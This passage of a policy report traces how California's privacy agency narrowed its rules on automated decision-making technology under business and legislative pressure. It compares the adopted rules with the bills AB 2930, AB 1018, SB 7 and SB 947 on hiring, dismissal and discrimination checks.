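At the May meeting, board member Brandie Nonnecke raised a related concern, warning that if the agency relied on industry to work out what risk assessments should look like, companies could end up "writing the exam by which they're graded". Nonnecke still voted for the revised draft.

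Over the whole rulemaking, the agency acted on businesses' requests, though they could complain that it ignored them in the second round, when it made no substantive changes. The adopted opt-out rules largely follow CalChamber's February proposal to cover only significant decisions made "without human involvement", and they leave out behavioral advertising and training, as it had also asked. The agency also deleted the separate duty to test whether systems that analyze people's faces, voices or bodies discriminate.

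The rules still require businesses to give notice before using ADMT and to explain the software's logic, though CalChamber objected to both requirements. Businesses must still complete risk assessments for significant decisions made with ADMT.

When OAL approved the rules, the CPPA announced in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) that they would ensure Californians kept "the strongest privacy protections in the country". This claim about privacy protection as a whole fits the ADMT definition less well, because the agency had narrowed that definition partly to bring it closer to other jurisdictions' laws.

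### Why the board narrowed the rules

In its Final Statement of Reasons, the CPPA said it wanted to focus on "a higher-risk use of ADMT at this time", meaning use without any human involvement, and to make the rules simpler for businesses to implement. It also cited public comments asking it to align the definition with other jurisdictions' laws. For the narrower list of significant decisions, it pointed to the European Union's data protection law and Colorado's privacy act.

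These reasons do not separate the legislators' influence from that of business, since both had filed public comments making similar arguments.

Alastair Mactaggart gave the clearest practical reason for caution of any board member, the fear of industry lawsuits. That fear may explain his vote, but it does not show why the other four agreed. Jennifer Urban, the chair, voted for the narrower draft although she had favored broad consumer control.

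Kara Williams, a law fellow at the privacy group EPIC, told CalMatters that each draft was weaker than the last and that this "seems to correlate pretty directly with pressure from the tech industry". The timing is consistent with her view, since the legislators wrote in February and the agency released its modified draft within two months. But the agency's leadership had also changed by then. Vinhcent Le, who had led the drafting of the AI rules, was no longer on the board, and Ashkan Soltani had left as executive director.

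Newsom's letter came too late to have started the narrowing, though it may have discouraged the board from reversing course on 1 May. His office's earlier contacts with the agency's staff could also have had an influence.

The wording of the rules is better evidence of business influence than the dates. The agency's new definition and CalChamber's proposal both use the phrase "without human involvement", but the agency may have been following laws elsewhere. It also added a test that makes the phrase harder for businesses to exploit, and wrote that it "may revisit this definition in future rulemaking packages".

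## The committee's own bills on automated decisions

While the agency wrote its rules, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly privacy committee, was trying to pass a law on the same subject. Her first bill, AB 331, stalled in the Assembly Appropriations Committee in 2023. She tried again with AB 2930 in 2024 and AB 1018 in 2025. The committee also heard two bills by Senator Jerry McNerney on automated decisions at work, SB 7 and SB 947. Newsom signed SB 947 in September 2026.

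### AB 2930 and the agency's memo

AB 2930 would have covered businesses and public bodies that used AI to make important decisions about people, in fields such as employment, housing, healthcare and criminal justice. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 2930* (2024), the staff analysis for its April hearing, developers and users of these tools would have had to assess them every year for discrimination. The bill would have banned the use of discriminatory tools, with civil penalties of $25,000 per violation. Users would also have had to notify people about the tool. People could have asked for a different process only if the tool alone made the decision and an alternative was technically feasible.

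The bill first applied to tools that were a "controlling factor" in a decision. Labor and consumer groups objected that an employer could escape it by having a person rubber-stamp the software's recommendations. Bauer-Kahan changed the test to "substantial factor", which a later version defined as anything capable of altering the outcome.

The committee's staff noticed that the bill and the agency's draft overlapped on risk assessments, notices and opt-outs, and suggested that Bauer-Kahan look for ways to align them. Business groups instead wanted the bill to override other regulation, to keep agencies from "getting ahead of the Legislature and Governor", and objected to leaving the subject to "unelected officials". Ten months later, 18 legislators made a version of this argument to the agency.

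The agency's staff also worried about the overlap. In July 2024, Mahoney (2024), in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, warned the board that businesses covered by both the bill and the CCPA would face two overlapping sets of requirements. The bill reached further than the draft rules, which applied only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as $25 million in annual revenue. Mahoney, the agency's deputy director for policy and legislation, recommended supporting the bill if Bauer-Kahan amended it to:

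- let the agency enforce it;
- let the agency write rules under parts of it;
- extend the opt-out to decisions in which software played a substantial role;
- tighten the exemptions, including the one for cybersecurity; and
- accept a risk assessment done under another law with the same requirements.

Bauer-Kahan had improved the bill's notices after earlier advice from the agency's staff, but said she needed more time to consider the other changes. The staff thought an opt-out limited to fully automated decisions was too narrow, but a year later the agency adopted much the same limit in its own rules.

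The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which later defended the agency's draft, opposed AB 2930 as a one-size-fits-all answer to a problem that depends heavily on context. Microsoft and Workday supported the bill but withdrew their support after amendments, according to Pluribus News' *Q&A*, an interview with Bauer-Kahan in late 2024. The Senate then narrowed the bill to employment, and Bauer-Kahan pulled it. She told Pluribus News that the definitions were still unsettled "at the 11th hour" and that she did not want to pass a messy bill that would need fixing.

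### AB 1018: a wider bill than the agency's rules

AB 1018 dropped the "substantial factor" test. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1018* (2025), the version the committee heard on 22 April 2025 applied to an automated decision system (ADS) used to "make or facilitate" a consequential decision. The agency had used the word "facilitate" in its first draft in 2023 and had been moving away from it since.

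The bill limited its definition of an ADS to systems that produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, and materially affect people. The definition excluded calculators and databases. Even so, the committee's staff conceded that the terms "arguably encompass" technologies that play a relatively minor role in decisions or pose little threat of discrimination.

| Subject | AB 1018, April 2025 version | Agency's adopted rules |
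|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of the systems, and the businesses and government agencies that use them | Businesses subject to the CCPA |
| Role of the software | Makes or facilitates the decision | Makes the decision without human involvement |
| Fields | Finance, housing, education, employment, healthcare, insurance, utilities, criminal justice, elections, government benefits and others | Finance, housing, education, employment, healthcare |
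| Opt-out | Yes, except in medical emergencies and for firms under the main federal law on financial privacy | Yes, unless the business offers a human appeal or another exception applies |
| After the decision | Notice within five days, then 30 days to correct information or appeal | Explanation on request |
| Checks on the software | Yearly evaluations by developers, and outside audits | Risk assessment by the business |

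In the earlier example, a company receives 1,000 job applications and a qualified recruiter reviews 200 of them. Under the adopted rules, the recruiter's 200 decisions are not automated. Under AB 1018, all 1,000 applicants would have received notices before and after the decision and could have appealed, because the software at least facilitated every decision. If the company ran six such searches in three years, it would have reached the bill's threshold of 6,000 people and had to hire an outside auditor to check the system's accuracy and its effects on different groups.

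Developers would have had to report whether a system was likely to affect protected groups differently, whether that effect was necessary, and whether they had considered alternatives. The earlier AB 2930 would have required them to judge whether discrimination was unlawful. The committee's staff explained that the new approach replaced what amounted to a legal opinion with factual disclosures that could be used as evidence under existing discrimination law.

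CalChamber, which led the business opposition, wanted to delete the notices, opt-outs and appeals, and to replace outside audits with self-assessments. It argued that the few existing auditors could charge inflated fees. The committee's staff accepted that audits were costly, which was why the bill exempted smaller users. They also thought appeals could be impractical, since an employer may already have filled the job. But they saw no reason why notices and opt-outs would be unworkable in every case.

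The bill also required those who used an ADS to follow any additional requirements in the agency's "duly adopted regulations". The committee's staff took this to apply to businesses already under the agency's jurisdiction. Bauer-Kahan's bill built on the agency's rulemaking, although two months earlier five of her colleagues on the committee had signed the letter telling the agency that it could not regulate AI. The clause did not settle the dispute over the agency's authority, because opponents could still argue that a regulation beyond the agency's powers was not duly adopted.

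CalChamber again asked for the bill to override agencies' rules. The committee's staff replied that there was "virtue in uniformity" if the standard was strong enough, and suggested that Bauer-Kahan keep exploring the issue. Newsom sent his own letter to the agency the next day.

### How AB 1018 stalled

AB 1018 passed the committee and the Assembly. In the Senate, financial firms complained that the bill let them refuse every opt-out request but still made them offer appeals. They said appeals would require a kind of manual underwriting that mortgage lenders had not regularly used in nearly three decades. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018* (2025), Bauer-Kahan agreed in July to exempt financial firms that develop and use their own systems from part of the bill.

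On 12 September Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan paused AB 1018 until the following year. She said in her office's *1018 Legislative Update* that the pause would allow more work with interested groups and "productive conversations with the Governor's office". The Senate moved the bill to its inactive file the next day at Senator Wiener's request, according to CalMatters' *AB 1018*.

AB 1018 appears to have died when the two-year session ended on 31 August 2026. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) includes SB 947 among the employment bills that passed that year, but not AB 1018. A related bill by Bauer-Kahan, AB 1405, became law in 2026, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). She had introduced it in 2025 to create a state enrollment process for AI auditors. California therefore has a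 framework for AI auditors, but apparently not the general duty to hire them that AB 1018 would have created.

### SB 7 and Newsom's veto

SB 7, which dealt only with work, would have required employers to notify workers at least 30 days before introducing an ADS, and to tell job applicants if they used one in hiring. Employers could not have relied solely on an ADS to discipline or dismiss a worker, or to "deactivate" a gig worker by cutting off access to the platform. If they relied mainly on an ADS for these decisions, a person would have had to review its output and any other relevant information.

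Like AB 1018, SB 7 left the agency's rules in place. It exempted employers that gave its required notices from giving similar ones under other state laws, but still required businesses subject to the CCPA to follow the agency's rules on automated decisions.

The committee passed SB 7 by 9 votes to 4 in July 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB7*. The Assembly passed it 45–17 on 11 September. The five committee members who had signed the February letter split in the Assembly vote, according to the roll call in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025). Gail Pellerin voted for the bill, Diane Dixon and Joe Patterson voted against it, and Jacqui Irwin and Cottie Petrie-Norris did not vote. Four of the five members who had asked the agency to defer to the Legislature therefore did not support this bill when the Legislature took up part of the subject. They may have objected to SB 7 in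 particular, though, and the roll call does not show why Irwin and Petrie-Norris did not vote.

Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. He objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply even to innocuous tools, and to a ban on using customer ratings as the main input for decisions about workers. He also wrote that the agency's new rules "partially covered" the use of software to discipline and dismiss workers, and that the state should assess how well those rules worked before enacting new laws.

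The law firm Fisher Phillips called SB 7 "duplicative" of the agency's rules in *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*, a stronger claim than Newsom made. Unlike the rules, SB 7 covered government employers and dismissals in which a qualified manager reviews the software's output and makes the decision.

Newsom's reasoning is also in tension with his April letter criticizing the agency's draft, though he could consistently support the narrower final rules. But those rules would not bind employers until January 2027, so no one could assess their effect soon.

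### What SB 947 adds for workers

McNerney returned in 2026 with SB 947, a narrower bill. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 947* (2026), its analysis for a 23 June hearing, quotes Newsom's first two objections to SB 7 but leaves out the paragraph about the agency's rules. McNerney had dropped the notices before use, the notices to job applicants and the limits on customer ratings. In committee, he also agreed to narrow an exemption for federal contractors so that it covers only work on aircraft, defense, national security and space.

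SB 947 was tougher than SB 7 in that it barred employers from using the software's output to discipline or dismiss a worker if a reviewer could not corroborate the output or found it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. CalChamber and its allies complained that the bill undid many of the amendments McNerney had accepted to SB 7.

The committee passed the bill 10–4, and the Senate gave final approval 29–10 on 31 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB947*. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, three months before employers had to comply with the rules he had wanted to assess first.

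Suppose warehouse software flags a worker as too slow and dismisses them with no human involved. The agency's rules require the employer to give notice beforehand and offer an opt-out or an appeal, whereas SB 947 bans the dismissal.

If a manager studies the score, has the authority to reject it, and dismisses the worker mainly because of it, the agency's ADMT duties do not apply. Under SB 947, someone must corroborate the score, and the employer must tell the worker about the software when announcing the dismissal. The worker can also ask about the data behind the decision. The agency's November 2024 draft would have covered this case, so SB 947 restores some of the protection the agency gave up, but only for discipline and dismissal.

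The June version also covered government employers, businesses of any size and independent contractors. Like SB 7, it provided that complying with the bill would not excuse businesses subject to the CCPA from similar notice duties elsewhere. A large private employer would therefore have to follow both SB 947 and the agency's rules.

A late change from "or" to "and" may have weakened the law. In June, the committee summarized the bill as banning software that would "predict or take adverse action against" workers for exercising their legal rights. The passed text, as Tobey and colleagues quote it, says "predict and take adverse action". An employer might now argue that it can use software to predict who will join a union, as long as it does not act against them.

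The labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce SB 947, but workers cannot sue under it, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. The June version of the bill set a penalty of $500 per violation, compared with a maximum of $25,000 in AB 1018.

*Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (Alajaji, 2026) reports that Newsom also signed AB 1883. The law bars workplace surveillance tools that use AI to infer employees' emotions or collect neural data, except for safety. The agency's ADMT duties no longer cover worker profiling, but this law limits one kind of it.

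Job applicants gain much less from SB 947. It does not require employers to tell them about an ADS, so they depend mainly on the agency's rules. If a recruiter properly reviews an applicant and then rejects them mainly because of a low ADS score, neither the bill nor the agency's rules give the applicant a right to notice or an explanation. AB 1018 would have given that applicant notice and a chance to appeal.
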